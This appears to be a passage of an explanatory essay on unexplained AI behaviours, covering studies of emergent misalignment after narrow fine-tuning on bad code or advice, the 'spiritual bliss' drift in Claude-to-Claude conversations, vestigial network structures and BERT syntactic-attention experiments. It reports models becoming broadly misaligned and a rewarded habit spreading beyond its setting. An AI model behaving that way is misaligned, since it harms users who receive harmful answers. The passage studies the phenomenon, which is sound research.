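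The persona features give a partial mechanism, but they don't explain why training uses them. The training examples contain only bad code or bad advice in one field, so a model could in principle learn to misbehave only there. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained models to do this, but they had to penalise changes in the models' answers elsewhere. Without the penalty, the models learned to misbehave generally. The general solution fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights than the narrow one, and small disturbances to the weights damaged the fit less. This makes sense if the model already represents malicious characters, because strengthening one of those representations fits all the examples, while the narrow solution also requires the model to learn where not to misbehave.

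In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using different schedules for the size of the training steps to see whether the outcome would change. No schedule produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and behaved meaningfully better on other subjects. Broad misalignment therefore seems nearly unavoidable with training recipes like theirs, although varying the step size tests only a few of the possible alternatives.

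### Disputes over the persona explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that the model takes on a generally evil character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that the effect depends on how similar a question is to the training examples. They took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer harmfully, recorded the activity each one caused in the model before fine-tuning, and measured how far this activity was from the average for the training examples.

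The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. For the models before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the relationship because it uses the layer with the strongest correlation in each model, but the pattern held in many layers.

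Presenting the content of the examples as code instead of advice cut the rate of misaligned answers roughly in half. A model that had simply switched to an evil character should not be so sensitive to format.

Li and colleagues also tested whether all misaligned models share one internal direction, as earlier work had claimed. An Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing a direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3 per cent. Removing the corresponding direction from a copy trained on insecure code raised that copy's rate to 15.3 per cent. At least some misaligned models therefore don't share the direction.

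In another comparison, Li and colleagues used an instruction to make ordinary models act evil. On average, the harmfulness of these models' answers had almost no correlation with distance (−0.08), while for fine-tuned models the correlation was −0.75. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from changing the persona. But in the Olmo model the two correlations were almost equal, at −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning.

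These results show that the effect depends on the training data, but they do not refute the persona-feature explanation. Li and colleagues did not test those features, and OpenAI found them in a different model by a different method. Both accounts could be partly right, because distance from the training examples might determine how strongly a question activates a persona feature. However, adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the average harmfulness of the answers by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale, and distance from the training data barely predicted these changes.

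*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) again found that narrow fine-tuning made models misaligned, but its internal measurements swung back and forth both when a model's behaviour was improving and when it was getting worse. The misalignment may therefore partly reflect superficial properties of the data and the tests. Researchers can now produce, reduce and partly predict emergent misalignment, but they have not agreed on a mechanism.

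### Conversations that end in spiritual bliss

Some puzzling behaviours still have no accepted explanation. One is the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic described in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, and the copies typically moved from philosophy to gratitude and spiritual themes, sometimes ending in emoji or silence. Something similar happened in about 13 per cent of longer tests in which the model had a specific task or role. Anthropic said it had not trained the model to do this.

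In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander proposed that Claude has a slight leaning towards spiritual subjects, which grows when two copies talk to each other. Each copy responds to what the other has just written and adds a little more of the same. If every reply made the leaning a fifth stronger, it would be about 95 times as strong after 25 replies. This would explain why conversations between two copies become so much stranger than conversations with people, who tend to change the subject.

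However, this process would amplify any leaning, so it doesn't explain why the conversations turn to spirituality rather than another subject. Alexander suspected that training had given Claude a slightly hippie-like character. Models from other developers were later found to drift in the same way, which makes a cause specific to Claude less likely. The models may have learned the pattern from similar text on the internet, or from text that other chatbots wrote. Nobody has published the experiments that would distinguish between these possibilities.

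A developer could start by holding the same kind of conversation between copies saved at different stages of training. If the drift appeared only after the stage that teaches the model its character, the developer could repeat that stage with different examples. Finding a feature that controls the drift would help explain how it happens, but the feature might be as hard to explain as the drift.

### Leftovers from training

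Some structures in a trained network may do nothing useful. Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) criticises the usual assumption that a network's structures are useful, and compares some of them to the human tailbone, which no longer serves its original function. A network might need a structure early in training, then learn a better method and keep the old structure. Other structures may be side effects of training that never had a function. A researcher could search the finished network indefinitely for a purpose that neither kind has.

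Removing a structure from a finished network does not always reveal the structure's role. Saphra points out in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that other parts of the network may have adapted to the noise a leftover structure produces, and may work badly without it. Removal would then do harm even though the network no longer needs what the structure originally did. Conversely, removing a structure may do no harm to the finished network even though the network could not have developed its present method without it.

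Image classifiers often contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class of picture, such as cats. Saphra recounts in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, which suggests that classifiers do not need them to recognise those classes. She thinks that nobody can say why a model works as it does without knowing how it developed.

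### Suppressing a structure to see whether a model needs it

Saphra and her colleagues tested a well-known structure in BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words in a sentence. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds nests", for example, one head may link "builds" to its subject and another to its object. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) calls this syntactic attention structure. Earlier researchers had found that removing such heads from a trained model did more damage than removing others, but by Saphra's argument this does not prove that the model needs the structure.

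Among Sellam and colleagues' 25 copies of BERT, each trained from a different seed, those with more of the structure were not noticeably better at grammar or at predicting words. This seemed to suggest that the structure was unimportant, but it may not have varied enough between copies for a difference to show.

About 20,000 steps into training, however, the heads suddenly specialised and the prediction error fell steeply. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at grammar. This order suggests that the specialisation helped, but something else could have caused both changes.

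Chen and colleagues therefore controlled the structure during training by adding a term to the error that training tries to reduce:

total error = prediction error + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ penalises attention to grammatically linked words, so training suppresses this structure, while a negative λ encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model rates the grammatical sentence as more likely, so guessing would give 0.50.

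| Syntactic attention structure | Prediction error | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made the model worse at both tasks and prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT needs the structure to handle complex grammar. This is better evidence than removing heads from a finished model, because the network had all of training to find another way. Its grammar score remained well above 0.50, so it did find one for part of the task. The penalty may itself have harmed performance, because it also discouraged attention to linked words for purposes unrelated to grammar.

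The last row suggests that the structure also competes with something else useful. When the researchers suppressed it only briefly, the model improved slightly, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When they suppressed it for much longer, the sudden specialisation never occurred, even after they removed the penalty. The timing of an event in training can therefore determine which structures the finished model has, and this would be hard to discover from the final weights alone.

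### The search for a theory of how mechanisms form

Experiments like this one explain a single structure at a time. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call for a mathematical theory of training that would explain how and why mechanisms form in general. They call it "learning mechanics" and say it should start from first principles and make predictions that experiments can check. Citing Saphra, they hope the theory will do for interpretability what the theory of evolution did for biology.

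Watching a network develop can already reveal structures that researchers had overlooked. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the training of a 3-million-weight transformer that several earlier papers, including some of their own, had examined. They measured how strongly each attention head's weights affected the prediction of different tokens, and plotted tokens with similar patterns close together. Tokens made of spaces and line breaks gradually separated from the rest, which revealed a structure that seems to count spaces. The plots were broadly similar for all four seeds.

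Simon and colleagues expect a general theory to describe mostly averages and broad statistics. Such a theory could perhaps predict that a rewarded habit will spread to settings where the reward does not apply, but someone would still have to examine the particular rewards and data to explain why the habit involved goblins.

### What solved cases can show

These cases show that a behaviour can baffle a model's own developers and still have an explanation. OpenAI explained the goblins by comparing the scores of answers with and without them, and people explained the glitch tokens by finding out where the strange names came from. Neither explanation depended on finding a circuit, so when a search for a circuit fails, the training records may still show how the behaviour arose.

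Such an explanation can be complete even if the behaviour was contingent. Suppose that OpenAI is right about the reward, but that only some training runs with that reward would have produced the habit of mentioning goblins. The reward, together with the events that turned playfulness into that habit, would still explain why this model has it. Syphilis explains paresis in the same way, on theories that don't require an explanation to make its outcome certain. Identifying a circuit would explain something separate, which is how the trained weights produce the word "goblin" in a particular sentence.

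We can't use the solved cases to estimate how often puzzles have explanations, because people are more likely to publish a solution than a failure. Suppose developers notice 100 strange behaviours and explain 30 of them. If they publish 80 per cent of the solved cases and 10 per cent of the unsolved ones, readers see 24 solved cases and 7 unsolved ones. Readers would then calculate a success rate of 77 per cent, when the true rate is 30 per cent.

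The solved cases may also have been unusually easy. Investigators can count a word like "goblin" automatically and compare answers with and without it. A gradual change in tone, or a habit that appears only in very long conversations, would be much harder to trace. To get a more reliable success rate, a developer could record every strange behaviour when somebody first reports it, before anyone knows whether it will be easy to explain, and later publish the whole list.
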